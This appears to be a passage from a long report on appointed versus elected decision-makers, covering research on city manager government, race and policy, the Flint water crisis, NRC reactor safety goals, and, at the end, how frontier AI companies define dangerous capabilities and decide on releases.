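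Recent studies disagree about how much the makeup of the electorate affects policy. *The Electoral and Policy Effects of Election Timing* (de Benedictis Kessner, 2023) finds that moving local elections to national election days brings in more young and less wealthy voters, but has almost no effect on the balance between the parties and doesn't change what local governments do. *Election Timing and the Politics of Urban Growth* (Ornstein, 2019) finds that homeowners make up a larger share of voters in separate city elections. In California, referendums to allow new housing fail more often on those dates, and cities that hold separate elections issue fewer building permits.

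Both findings can be true. Homeowners and renters often want different things from a zoning vote, even when they support the same party, and an average over many policies could hide an effect on housing. A small drop in turnout might leave a city's total budget unchanged but still affect whether the river flats get a sewer.

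## Statistical studies of policy, race and performance in manager cities

Lower turnout matters most if it changes what governments do. Political scientists and economists have looked for such changes by comparing taxes, police numbers and borrowing costs in cities with managers and cities with elected mayors. They have also asked why cities adopted the manager plan, including whether white residents used it to limit the power of Black voters.

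### How closely policy follows residents

In *Reformism and Public Policies in American Cities* (1967), the political scientists Robert Lineberry and Edmund Fowler compared 200 cities with more than 50,000 people. They examined how closely a city's taxes and spending followed its social make-up, including how many residents owned their homes and how many came from immigrant families. Taxes and spending followed social make-up less closely in cities with managers, at-large elections and nonpartisan ballots. They concluded that reform had made city governments less responsive to the divisions among their residents.

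Chris Tausanovitch and Christopher Warshaw reached a different result in *Representation in Municipal Government* (2014). They combined large national surveys to estimate how liberal or conservative the average resident was in every American city and town with more than 20,000 people. Liberal cities taxed and spent more than conservative ones. Elected mayors, at-large elections and nonpartisan elections made little consistent difference to how closely policy followed opinion. *Pushing the City Limits*, which covers more than 2,000 midsize cities, also found that voters' preferences help explain local budgets, as cities increased spending on several services when they became more Democratic.

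The cities changed between the two studies. *Municipal Reform in Mayor-Council Cities*, by Frederickson, Logan and Wood, describes manager cities that have added directly elected mayors, full-time paid council members and council seats elected by district. The 2014 study therefore compared manager and mayor governments that were more similar than those in the 1967 study.

The methods also differ. Lineberry and Fowler relied heavily on correlations, which can be weaker in one group of cities even if governments in both groups respond equally. Suppose that taxes everywhere rise by 50 cents a head for each percentage point of renters, and that unrelated causes move taxes by about $10 either way. If the share of renters has a standard deviation of 20 points among mayor cities and 5 points among manager cities, its correlation with taxes is 0.71 in the mayor cities but 0.24 in the manager cities.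 Part of the 1967 result could therefore reflect only that manager cities resembled one another more than mayor cities did.

Tausanovitch and Warshaw's measure has a different weakness, because it compares policy with the views of the average resident. Their study is good evidence that manager cities today don't ignore public opinion in general, but much weaker evidence about whether they ignore groups that lose every council election.

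### Black migration and the spread of city managers

Between 1940 and 1970, about 3.4 million Black Americans left the South in the second wave of the Great Migration. Many moved from places that had kept them from voting to places where they could vote. Grumbach, Mickey and Ziblatt (2024), in *The Insulation of Local Governance from Black Electoral Power*, argue that cities outside the South responded by moving power from elected mayors to appointed managers. In their sample, the share of cities with managers rose from 15% in 1940 to 42% in 1972.

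Black newspapers generally opposed the plan. Black voters had helped repeal it in Cleveland in 1931, and when reformers tried to revive it four years later, the *Cleveland Call and Post* warned that at-large elections would unseat the city's three Black councilmen. In Atlantic City in 1940, a Black speaker suggested that the mostly Black Third Ward might accept a manager in return for a promise to desegregate hotels, restaurants and other public places, but the plan's supporters made no such promise.

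Comparing cities with many and few Black migrants would be misleading, because migrants chose where to go. Many may have preferred cities with plenty of public jobs, where a political machine was often strong enough to block a manager charter. Grumbach and colleagues therefore used an instrument, meaning a source of migration unrelated to conditions in the receiving city. The economist Ellora Derenoncourt had built one from migrants' tendency to follow earlier migrants from the same Southern county.

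Suppose that 20% of the people who left one Alabama county before 1940 went to Detroit and 2% went to Columbus. If a fall in cotton prices later drives 10,000 people out of that county, the method predicts that 2,000 will go to Detroit and 200 to Columbus. Adding these predictions across all Southern counties gives each Northern area an expected inflow that depends on events in the South.

Grumbach and colleagues ranked commuting zones (groups of counties that share a labour market) by their inflow of Black migrants and used predictions of that inflow to estimate its effect.

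| | Without controls | With controls |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in the chance of having a manager, per percentile of migration | 0.23 points | 0.75 points |
| Same, for a move from the 44th to the 89th percentile | 10 points | 34 points |
| Chance of an estimate this far from zero if migration had no effect | 8.8% | 3.9% |

The area around Lancaster and Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, is at the 44th percentile, and the area around Philadelphia is at the 89th. The controls include region, manufacturing employment and Black migration before 1940. The instrument predicts actual migration well and, as expected of a valid instrument, is unrelated to which cities already had managers in 1940. Leaving out the thirteen largest cities barely changes the results.

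The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. Adding controls more than triples the estimate, and the larger figure implies that going from Lancaster's level of migration to Philadelphia's would have a larger effect than everything else that happened to the average city over 32 years. The areas with the largest inflows, including Detroit and Los Angeles, account for much of the relationship.

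A bigger problem is that the study measures migration for the whole commuting zone but charter changes for individual cities. Beverly Hills counts as a city with heavy Black migration because it is near Los Angeles, and Grosse Pointe Park because it is near Detroit. Both adopted managers in these years and had very few Black residents. White voters there may have acted before Black families could arrive. But the migration also led many white families to leave central cities for suburbs, where middle-class voters often favored managers for other reasons. In that case, Black migration would still have caused the spread of managers, but not through efforts to weaken a growing Black electorate.

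The instrument would be invalid if events in the South affected Northern charters in some other way. White Southerners left in even larger numbers than Black Southerners, although about half later returned. If both groups followed the same routes, the study's estimates may partly reflect the influence of white migrants, since its main model doesn't control for white migration.

Of the 167 cities that switched to a manager, 39 had previously been run by commissions and three by town meetings, rather than by mayors. Santa Monica, California, the study's case history, was one of the 39. In 1946 its Chamber of Commerce and main newspaper, the *Evening Outlook*, backed a charter that replaced three commissioners elected at large with a manager and seven council members, also elected at large. All fifteen people elected to draft the charter were white, and fourteen lived in the richest part of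 town.

Santa Monica's nonwhite population was small but had grown by 69% in six years. The *Evening Outlook* dismissed "the cry that 'minorities must be represented'" and looked forward to a "remarkably homogeneous community". Opponents asked where Black, Jewish, Mexican and working-class residents would go for help if one group controlled the manager and, through the manager, the police. On the same day as the charter vote, Californians voted on a ban on racial discrimination in employment. Precinct returns suggest that about 85% of Santa Monica voters who opposed the ban supported the charter, while more than two-thirds of those who favoured the ban opposed the charter.

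These percentages are estimates, because ballots are secret, but together with the newspaper's editorials they make a convincing case that race influenced the choice. The later losses are harder to attribute to the manager. By one historian's count, fifteen of sixteen Hispanic candidates for local office lost over the following six decades, but elections were at large both before and after the change. District seats might have helped those candidates, with or without a manager. Grumbach and colleagues also cite Alexander Sahn's finding that the Great Migration led cities to cut the number of council seats and fill more of them at large. The effects of managers and election rules are therefore as hard to separate here as in the studies of turnout.

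White residents could also respond by founding new municipalities. McCasland, Monarrez and colleagues (2025), in *Shattered Metropolis*, used a similar instrument and estimated that Black migration in the 1940s led to the founding of more than 800, most of them predominantly white. But the same migration gave Black Americans more power in national politics. Calderon, Fouka and Tabellini (2021), in *Racial Diversity, Electoral Preferences, and the Supply of Policy*, found that it increased support for the Democratic Party and encouraged civil rights activism outside the South.

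In October 2023 the Cambridge Charter Review Committee (2023), in Massachusetts, put the study on file at the request of Nikolas Bowie, a committee member and law professor, who suggested it might help explain why cities "like Cambridge" had adopted managers. Cambridge is an awkward example because it isn't on the study's list of cities that switched between 1940 and 1972, and because it adopted its manager together with proportional representation, which makes it easier for minorities to win seats. An average across hundreds of cities also can't show why a particular one changed its charter.

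### Spending and police under electoral pressure

Reformers said managers would save money. Lineberry and Fowler found somewhat lower taxes and spending in manager cities, but the study of charter changes from 1900 to 1940 found no effect on total spending. *Government Form and Public Spending* (Coate and Knight 2011) found that cities with mayors spent less than manager cities, both in comparisons between cities and in cities that changed their form of government.

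Coate and Knight's explanation for this is that a new project needs the support of both the mayor and the council in a mayor-council city, but only of the council in a manager city. If the mayor and the council each have a 60% chance of supporting a project, and they decide independently, it passes 60% of the time in a manager city and 36% of the time in a mayor-council city. Residents who want more public works may therefore prefer the manager plan, and those who want lower taxes may prefer a mayor, so a majority could reasonably choose either. Overall, the evidence gives no good reason to expect a manager to make government cheaper.

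Police staffing offers a more direct test of electoral pressure, because hiring police is visible and usually popular. Vlaicu and Whalley (2016), in *Hierarchical accountability in government*, extended the theory of pandering to a manager who answers to a council. Voters who know little about policy can leave oversight of the manager to a better-informed council, which can keep a manager who made an unpopular but correct decision. In data from American cities, managers employed fewer people in popular jobs than mayors did and adjusted staffing more flexibly. The difference was larger in election years and smaller in cities where voters had more expertise.

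The election-year result helps separate electoral motives from causes that would affect police numbers every year, such as any difference in crime between mayor and manager cities. Suppose a mayor's city has 200 officers in ordinary years and 210 in election years, while a similar manager's city has 180 and 182. The gap of 20 officers in ordinary years could have many causes, but its growth to 28 in election years suggests that the mayor was hiring with the election in mind.

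Enikolopov (2010), in *Politicians, Bureaucrats and Targeted Redistribution*, found a similar pattern among full-time public employees in general. Local governments with elected chief executives employed significantly more of them, and the difference grew in election years. Enikolopov interprets the extra jobs as patronage, jobs that politicians give out to win support.

Extra police could still be worth having if voters want them and they reduce crime. A newer study of cities that elected a mayor backed by the police union makes this less likely, at least for such mayors (Carreri, Teso and Yu, 2025). The force grew considerably but did not perform better, and may have performed worse. These mayors owed something to the union as well as to the general public, so the result doesn't show that police hiring under ordinary electoral pressure is wasteful.

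Elections may also put less pressure on the councils that employ managers. Grumbach and colleagues cite research finding that incumbents were least likely to lose in manager cities with at-large elections. This could mean that residents were satisfied, or that dissatisfied residents had little chance of winning.

### Borrowing, corruption and services

The clearest sign that appointed experts do better work comes from city treasurers, whom some Californian cities elect and others appoint. Whalley (2013), in *Elected versus Appointed Policy Makers*, found that appointing the treasurer reduced a city's cost of borrowing by 19% to 31%. A city that would otherwise pay $500,000 a year in interest would save between $95,000 and $155,000.

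Managing debt is also the kind of work Alesina and Tabellini recommended giving to bureaucrats, and almost every resident gains if the city pays less interest. A treasurer's success at borrowing cheaply is weak evidence about who should decide what to build with the money.

Evidence on corruption also favours managers, though it is less secure. In *Ethics by Design* (2019), Kimberly Nelson and Whitney Afonso found that municipalities with managers were 57% less likely to have had corruption convictions than those with mayors. Professional training and a council that can dismiss the manager might both discourage corruption. But convictions also depend on where prosecutors look. Cities with a long history of machine politics were also more likely to keep their mayors, so some of the difference may have existed before any city hired a manager.

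Researchers have often measured innovation by counting the new practices that cities adopted. M. Jae Moon's *The Evolution of E-Government among Municipalities* (2002) found that manager cities were more likely to have a website and had usually set one up earlier. Moon also found that online government had not yet delivered many of its promised benefits, such as lower costs, so early adoption is weak evidence of better government.

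Researchers know little about whether residents of manager cities get cleaner water or better roads. Jered Carr's 2015 review of research on the manager plan found few direct comparisons of the quality of basic services. Budgets are easier to compare. According to research cited by Grumbach and colleagues, manager cities had sounder budgets after the 2008 financial crisis but also made deeper cuts. Taxpayers may be more likely to see this as good management than people who relied on the services that were cut.

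### When cities adopted the plan and gave it up

*The Adoption and Abandonment of Council-Manager Government* (Choi, Feiock and Bae, 2013) describes a less tidy history of the manager plan than the usual account of a long rise followed by stability. The study followed 191 cities for 75 years. All had more than 30,000 people in 1930, the power to choose their own form of government, and either a manager or a mayor-council system.

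| Years | Changed from mayor to manager | Changed from manager to mayor |
|---|---|---|
| 1930–1945 | 12 | 5 |
| 1945–1955 | 19 | 4 |
| 1955–1965 | 5 | 6 |
| 1965–1980 | 2 | 4 |
| 1980–2005 | 18 | 22 |

More than half of the adoptions before 1965 came in the decade after the Second World War. Since 1965, more of these cities have given up the plan than have adopted it. In a typical five-year period before 1965, about 4.2% of the cities with mayors adopted the plan and 3.2% of those with managers abandoned it. In a typical period afterwards, about 2.2% adopted it and 4.2% abandoned it. Voters or their representatives therefore sometimes undid the delegation, but a manager city was still very likely to keep the plan from one five-year period to the next.

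Choi and colleagues expected cities with larger nonwhite populations to prefer mayors. Before 1965, the nonwhite share of a city's population had no significant link to adoption of the manager plan. But the study's coefficients imply that, among cities that already had managers, those with a nonwhite share ten percentage points higher had about 65% lower odds of going back to a mayor.

The lack of a link to adoption does not contradict Grumbach and colleagues, because the estimate is too imprecise. It is consistent with anything from about 35% lower to 50% higher odds of adoption for the same ten-point difference. Choi and colleagues also included Southern cities, left out commission cities and many smaller towns, and measured the size of the nonwhite population instead of the arrival of new migrants. Their result on abandonment fits the idea that white majorities kept managers to limit the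 influence of Black voters. It also fits a simpler explanation, that minorities who wanted a mayor could not win one under the existing election rules.

Party and the economy also mattered. Before 1965, a Republican presidential vote share ten points higher was associated with about 80% higher odds of adopting the plan and about 45% lower odds of abandoning it. Neither association appears after 1965. High unemployment made adoption more likely before 1965 and may have made abandonment more likely afterward. Choi and colleagues suggest that local leaders may change the form of government partly to show that they are responding to hard times.

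### Comparing cities that chose their own governments

Cities are more likely to change their charters in hard times, so a new government can get credit for a recovery that would have happened anyway. This bias can just as easily favor mayors as managers, depending on which system the city adopts.

Comparisons of different cities in the same year can also mislead, because the cities differ in more than their form of government. Carter found that manager cities still have relatively young, mobile and middle-class populations, though much more diverse ones than forty years earlier. Such cities might borrow cheaply and have few corruption cases under any form of government. Researchers can adjust for income and age, but less easily for how much residents trust one another or how strong the local party organisations used to be.

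Low turnout was partly a cause of the manager plan rather than an effect of it. Amy Bridges and Richard Kronick found that cities with lower turnout in 1908 were much more likely to have adopted the plan by 1934. In their account, reformers won many charter votes because registration rules and literacy tests had kept working-class opponents away from the polls. A study that compared those cities only in 1940 would attribute low turnout to the manager plan, even though low turnout had helped reformers get the plan adopted.

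Following the same cities over time accounts for differences between them that don't change, which is why the election-year comparisons of police and other city jobs are persuasive. Instrumental variables can account for some of the remaining differences. Vlaicu and Whalley checked their results using unusual rainfall in the early twentieth century as an instrument, since it influenced whether cities adopted the plan for reasons that no longer apply. This check works if the rainfall affects how many police a city employs today only through the city's form of government, which seems plausible.

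But an instrument of this kind measures a manager's effect only in cities where the weather determined whether they hired one. A city that hired a manager to deal with its water supply might have had a council that represented most of its residents. Where leaders wanted a manager to keep Black or labour candidates from power, the manager would have taken instructions from a very different council, and the effects on policy could have differed too.

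## Two case reports of safety decisions by appointed officials

Following a single decision from start to finish helps show how appointed officials come to make a dangerous choice and why nobody stops them in time. Averages over hundreds of cities can't show this. Two American cases left unusually full records: a change of water supply in Flint, Michigan, and the limit that federal regulators set in 1986 on the risk a nuclear reactor may add to the lives of people nearby.

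### Flint's emergency managers

A city manager answers to an elected council, but from late 2011 to April 2015 Flint had managers who answered to the state. Flint, a car-making centre of about 100,000 people, had lost many of its jobs and much of its tax revenue. Governor Rick Snyder declared a financial emergency, and Michigan law then let the state appoint an emergency manager with the powers of both the mayor and the council. The elected officials had only the powers the manager gave back to them.

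Michigan's voters rejected this law in a referendum in November 2012. The legislature passed a similar one the next month and attached an appropriation, which shielded it from another referendum. An ordinary council can dismiss its manager at any time, but the new law let a council remove an emergency manager only by a two-thirds vote and only after the manager had served for 18 months. Flint had four managers in three and a half years, and none of them served that long under the new law.

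Flint had long bought treated water from Detroit. In March 2013 its council voted 7–1 to join a new regional pipeline from Lake Huron, which would take about three years to build. The vote left open where the city would get its water until then. MIRS News Service's *Flint task force slams EM law, all levels of government* (2016) quotes the Flint Water Advisory Task Force, a panel that Snyder later appointed, as concluding that "Emergency managers, not locally elected officials, made the decision" to use the Flint River.

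Flint switched its water supply to the river to save money, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Michigan state officials accountable in Flint water crisis*. Darnell Earley, the emergency manager at the time, had been city manager of Saginaw, and his successor, Jerry Ambrose, had handled Flint's finances. Their job was to balance the budget, and neither was a water specialist. The supervisor of the treatment plant's laboratory wrote to the state's environmental agency that the plant wasn't ready, and that sending out its water would be against his direction. Eight days later, on 25 April 2014, Flint made the switch.

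The specialists at the Michigan Department of Environmental Quality, however, made the worst technical mistake. Detroit had treated its water with a phosphate that coats the inside of pipes and keeps lead from dissolving. Federal rules required a city of Flint's size to keep up such treatment, but the department told Flint that it could test the water for a year before deciding whether to treat it. Without the phosphate, the more corrosive river water stripped the coating from the city's lead pipes.

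### Complaints, assurances and a vote without force

Residents soon complained about rashes and the water's colour and smell. The city found bacteria in the water that summer and told people to boil it. In October 2014, General Motors stopped using the water at its engine plant because it was corroding parts. Earley let the company go back to Detroit water through a neighbouring township, an option households did not have.

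In January 2015, the city notified residents that the water had exceeded the federal limit for chlorine by-products. Detroit offered to reconnect Flint, and the emergency manager declined. On 23 March the council voted 7–1 to do whatever was necessary to return to Detroit's supply. Ambrose, by then the emergency manager, called the vote "incomprehensible", since the water met state and federal standards and Detroit's would cost more than $12 million a year. The vote had no legal force, so Flint stayed on the river. Ambrose left a month later when the state declared the emergency over, but a state loan agreement barred the city from returning to Detroit's supply without the state's approval.

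The council had voted without knowing about the lead. One household's water had tested at 104 parts per billion in February, against a federal action level of 15. In June, a specialist at the federal Environmental Protection Agency warned in a memo that the city was not treating its water for corrosion, but the specialist's superiors did not act. State officials had two high readings removed from Flint's test results, which brought the official figure below the action level. In July, the state environmental agency's spokesman said that anyone worried about lead in Flint's water could relax.

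Outsiders proved the agency wrong. Engineers at Virginia Tech tested water from hundreds of homes, and Mona Hanna-Attisha, a local paediatrician, found from hospital records that the share of young children with high blood lead levels had roughly doubled. The state health department confirmed her analysis on 1 October 2015, and Flint returned to Detroit water on 16 October, according to the timeline in the Michigan Civil Rights Commission's *MCRC Executive Summary*.

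| | What they knew by mid-2015 | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | The water looked and smelled bad | Complain, protest or sue |
| City council | Complaints and the chlorine violation | Vote, without legal effect while a manager was in charge |
| Emergency manager, until April | Costs, complaints and the state's assurances | Return to Detroit water at once |
| State environmental agency | Lead tests, and the lack of corrosion treatment | Order the treatment |
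| Governor | Complaints, and what state agencies reported | Replace the manager, or pay for the return to Detroit |

Snyder could have overruled the emergency managers at any point, but his office was getting its facts from the agency that had made the mistake. Michigan Public (2016) quotes the task force's finding that the governor's office kept relying on incorrect information from the environmental and health departments despite months of complaints and growing evidence from outside experts.

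Flint used the river for nearly eighteen months. If the council had kept its powers and could have found the money, the city might have stopped almost seven months earlier. But an elected government might also have chosen the river in the first place, to save the same money on the same bad advice. Elections don't prevent false assurances either. In 2018 Newark, New Jersey, which has an elected mayor, told residents that its water was absolutely safe to drink, although tests had been finding too much lead in it since 2017.

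### The inquiry and the courts

The task force published its report in March 2016. Although the governor had appointed its members, they concluded that the causes lay "primarily at the feet of the state" (quoted in Torrence, 2016, *Flint Water Advisory Task Force Issues Final Report on Flint Water Crisis*). They blamed failures by state agencies and misjudgements by the emergency managers. Michigan Public (2016) also reported that co-chair Chris Kolb said officials "never backed off" the environmental agency's decisions, however many red flags they saw.

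The report criticized the emergency manager law for more than the choice of people. *Task Force Slams Flint Crisis, Demands Review Of Emergency Manager Law* (Egan and Dolan, 2016) reports that the law had removed checks and balances, and that the panel urged Snyder to look for an alternative that kept locally elected officials involved. Hiring a water engineer as emergency manager would have solved only part of the problem the panel described. An engineer might have insisted on the phosphate, but one who trusted the state's reading of the rules could have made the same error, and the council would still have had no power to correct it.

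The courts gave residents money but did not restore the power they had lost. In September 2016 a federal appeals court upheld the emergency manager law and found no fundamental right under the US Constitution to elect local legislators. The man who challenged Galveston's appointed commissioners a century earlier had raised a similar issue. In 2019 the same court let residents sue officials for violating their bodily integrity, and in November 2021 a judge approved a $626 million settlement, of which the state paid $600 million.

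The criminal prosecutions ended in 2023, and nobody went to prison. Prosecutors charged fifteen officials in the first years after the crisis, and seven pleaded no contest to misdemeanours. A new team dropped the remaining cases in 2019 to start again, and in 2021 it charged nine people, including Snyder, Earley and Ambrose. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the single judge who had issued the indictments had no authority to do so. Even successful prosecutions would have come too late to protect the children who had already drunk the water.

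### How safe a reactor should be

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian reactors. The president nominates its five commissioners, and the Senate confirms them. In 1954, Congress required "adequate protection" of the public but didn't define it. For two decades, regulators approved reactors without stating how much risk they were accepting. Nobody had a method for estimating a plant's overall risk until 1975. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission urged the NRC to explain what level of safety it was aiming for.

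The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history by a member of the agency's staff, traces the goals to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of independent specialists that Congress created to advise the regulators. The committee proposed a trial set in 1980. The history calls setting such criteria a "predominantly social and political" task and estimating a plant's risk a technical one.

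The policy that the NRC adopted in August 1986 sets two qualitative goals. A nuclear plant should add no significant risk to any individual's life and health, and its risk to society should be no greater than that of competing ways to generate electricity. Two numerical targets make these goals more precise. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of dying in all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

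An American's risk of dying in an accident is about 5 in 10,000 a year. The limit is a thousandth of that:

0.001 × 5/10,000 = 5/10,000,000, or 1 in 2 million a year

Suppose 1,000 people live within a mile of a plant that runs for 40 years. About 20 of them would die in other accidents over that time, and the limit allows the reactor to add 0.02 deaths, or one death for every 50 such plants. Because the limit is a fraction of other risks, it would double if deaths from other accidents doubled, even though the reactor was no safer.

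### Estimating the risk and choosing the limit

Engineers estimate the risk from a plant from how often each step towards an accident happens. Suppose a reactor's main cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, emergency cooling fails after 1 break in 100, and the containment building then fails 1 time in 10. The plant would release a large amount of radiation once in a million years. If such a release killed 1 neighbour in 10, each neighbour's risk of dying from one would be 1 in 10 million a year, well within the limit. But if an earthquake strong enough to break the pipe also tended to damage the pumps, emergency cooling might fail 1 time in 10. Each neighbour's risk would then be 1 in a million a year, twice the limit.

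Real estimates can be off by this much. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the industry, pointed to two Tennessee plants, Sequoyah and Watts Bar, with the same design and owner. An accident at Watts Bar was originally estimated to be about 13 times as likely as one at Sequoyah. After recalculation, the estimate fell to twice as likely. The advisory committee also told the NRC in 1987 that nobody could calculate precise values of risk.

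Better data on pumps and pipes can narrow that uncertainty, but they can't show that 0.1% is the right limit. Many industry commenters wanted 1%, which would have let a plant add ten times as much risk. Other proposals from the same years differed even more, although the people proposing them had much the same technical evidence.

| Proposal | Yearly risk of death that a plant may add, per million people |
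|---|---|
| Chauncy Starr, Electric Power Research Institute (upper bound) | 100 |
| Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry group | 10 |
| NRC, 1986 | 0.5 from prompt death, plus about 2 from cancer |

The comparison is rough because the Forum's limit applied to the most exposed person, the NRC's applied to an average neighbour, and Starr combined the upper bound with a much stricter target for designers. Still, a fortyfold range among people who all knew the engineering is hard to explain as a technical disagreement. They differed about how much risk a plant's neighbours should have to bear. The city engineer who had to choose which district got the first sewer faced the same gap between facts and aims, as do AI companies when they set their own safety thresholds.

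The Forum and the NRC also differed on how much to spend on safety. The Forum proposed spending up to $100 to spare the public one person-rem of radiation (one rem received by one person), which it treated as equivalent to $1 million per life saved. The NRC tried out a figure of $1,000, or about $10 million per life by the same conversion. A $3 million safety system expected to save one life would therefore be worth installing under the NRC's figure but not under the Forum's.

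The 1986 limits also don't account for how many people live near a plant. An accident that happened once in 2 million years and killed everyone within a mile would just meet the limit on prompt deaths, whether 100 people lived there or 50,000. The advisory committee had wanted to give extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once, but the final limits left this out. The omission may matter more than the choice between 0.1% and 1% for a technology whose worst outcome is a catastrophe.

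### Who took part and who could object

The NRC held two workshops in 1981 with people from industry, universities and public interest groups. It published draft safety goals for public comment in February 1982, then revised them and tried them out for two years before adopting the final version. This process gave organised groups several chances to change the numbers in the goals, but much less opportunity to people who lived beside a reactor and had no organisation to read the drafts for them.

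Some objections changed the policy. The 1983 version averaged the cancer risk over everyone within 50 miles, which would have diluted the higher risk to people close to the plant. NRC staff and the advisory committee preferred 10 miles, and the commissioners agreed. The committee also feared that cost-benefit analysis would dominate safety decisions, and the final policy left out the $1,000 figure. But the commissioners set no goal for contaminated land or lost property, although the committee had raised that problem in 1980.

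The goals did not bind any particular plant. Regulators used them to judge whether the rules as a whole were strict enough, and presumed that a plant following the rules was safe. In 1990 the commissioners said the estimates were still too uncertain to serve as licensing standards. This was sensible given the difference between Sequoyah and Watts Bar, but it meant that a neighbour couldn't stop a plant by showing that it exceeded the 0.1% limit.

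Neighbours and advocacy groups had other ways to object. They could ask for a hearing on a licence or challenge the agency's rules in a federal appeals court. In 1987 the Union of Concerned Scientists persuaded a court to strike down an NRC rule on when existing plants had to make safety improvements, and the NRC had to rewrite it. The court held that the agency could not consider costs when deciding what adequate protection required, but could consider them for improvements beyond that level.

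### Changes to the rules since 2024

In drafting Part 53, a new licensing rule for advanced reactors, NRC staff proposed making the 1986 health objectives binding. The commissioners refused in March 2024. According to NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2024), each applicant would instead propose its own measure of the plant's total risk and a method for showing that the design met it. The agency would have to approve the measure, but approval alone would not mean the plant was safe enough.

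The public could read the commissioners' reasons, because the NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2024) includes each commissioner's vote and comments. One set of comments, also published by the NRC, argued that the safety goals were meant for reactors in general and not for individual plants. *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Charts a Path Forward on Part 53*, by the Breakthrough Institute, which favours nuclear power, likewise called the health objectives unworkable as a binding measure. The objection was reasonable, since nobody could detect 0.02 extra deaths over 40 years in the records of a small town. But a single published limit is easier for outsiders to debate than a different measure for every design.

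The NRC issued the final rule in March 2026, after receiving 158 public comments on its draft (Nuclear News, *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*, 2026). The rule lets developers propose sites in more densely populated areas if an assessment of the risk to society supports them, a change that Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) explains as a response to smaller reactors. Someone will therefore have to decide how much risk to a whole community is acceptable, which the 1986 numbers do not specify.

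By then, elected politicians had taken a much more active part. President Donald Trump ordered a "wholesale revision" of the agency's rules in May 2025, and the next month dismissed Christopher Hanson, a commissioner who had been its chairman until that January. Hanson said that Trump had given no cause, though the statute required one. In July 2026 the NRC proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing and a separate rule that would drop the requirement to keep radiation exposure "as low as is reasonably achievable". Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (2026) reports the officials' view that the requirement had led to open-ended demands at very low doses. The proposal keeps the existing exposure limits, according to Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026).

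These changes may well be right, and the public could comment on them. But the NRC opened eight proposed rules for comment in July and August alone, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules*, and few people outside the industry can respond to that much technical material in two months. In November the agency also narrowed the advisory committee's reviews to new kinds of reactor and other significant safety issues. It did so by direct final rule, a procedure in which an agency skips the usual proposal and withdraws the rule if it receives serious objections. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) quotes the committee's chairman in support of the change.

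### Reasons, appeals and the power to overrule

Flint's emergency managers and the NRC's commissioners were appointed, and both groups relied on technical staff who could be wrong. The NRC had to publish its reasons before a rule took effect, so engineers, companies and critics could challenge them while the NRC could still change the rule. In Flint, the reasoning for not adding phosphate became public only after a resident, a federal specialist and outside scientists investigated.

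Critics of the NRC could also appeal to judges whose careers did not depend on the agency, while Flint's council could appeal only to the officials who had taken away its powers, and the lawsuits took years.

Both systems had someone who could overrule the experts, but that power was useful only when its holder had reliable information and a reason to act. Snyder had the power but lacked the information. The same power can also be used to loosen safety rules, as Trump's orders to the NRC show. Those orders are a form of public control, since voters chose the president, but the people within a mile of a reactor are a tiny part of the national electorate and can be outvoted by a majority that wants cheaper electricity.

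The two cases can show how a safeguard works or breaks down, but not how often, and comparing them isn't a fair test of any one safeguard. Flint is famous because it failed, and the NRC's goals are easy to study because the agency published so much. Flint's was a quick decision to save money in a poor city, while the NRC took seven years to set a general policy. Flint's harm also showed up in children's blood within months, whereas decades without a prompt death from an American power reactor can't show whether plants meet a limit of 1 in 2 million.

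Anyone in Flint could send tap water to a laboratory, and a hospital already held blood test results. People worried about an AI model may lack this kind of independent evidence. Before the model's release, only the developer and those it gives access can test it, so an outsider can't detect a false assurance unless someone has the power to require access.

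## Who decided on frontier AI releases from 2023 to 2026

Until 2026, AI companies in the United States decided for themselves when to release frontier models. That year the federal government began to intervene, and for 18 days in June it kept two of the most capable models off the market. The record of these decisions is short and comes mostly from company documents and news reports. It shows fairly well who had the power to decide, but it can't show whether their decisions were good, because nobody knows what would have happened if a company had released a model it held back, or held back one it released.

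### How companies define a dangerous model

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI division, each publish a framework that lists dangerous capabilities and the safeguards a model with those capabilities should have. All three cover biological weapons, but they set the threshold in different terms:

- Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model crosses it by significantly helping people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage.
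- Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model crosses it by giving a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021.
- Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model crosses it by helping people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale".

These definitions describe what a model can do, but don't state how likely a disaster has to be before the risk is too high. When nuclear regulators set a limit of 1 in 2 million a year, critics could argue that it was too high or too low. A standard like "significantly help" is harder to challenge because its meaning is unclear. If a model raises a biology student's chance of making a weapon from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500, two honest testers could disagree about whether that is significant. Google concedes that its assessments "will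 often involve some level of subjective analysis", and aims to balance safety with innovation.

The thresholds for models that speed up AI research look more exact. OpenAI's highest threshold is a model generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. One of Anthropic's tests is whether AI progress has doubled in speed. In its example, developers normally triple both the computing power they use and the efficiency of their algorithms each year, a ninefold gain, so two years of progress in one would be an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). But Anthropic also has to judge whether automation, rather than extra staff or chips, plausibly caused much of the doubling.

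### Who makes the final decision

At Anthropic, staff experts write a report on the company's risks every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the company's scaling policy, decide whether the report is adequate and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and help choose its directors. The board and the trust must approve a report only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on a comparison with the risks that other companies' models already pose.

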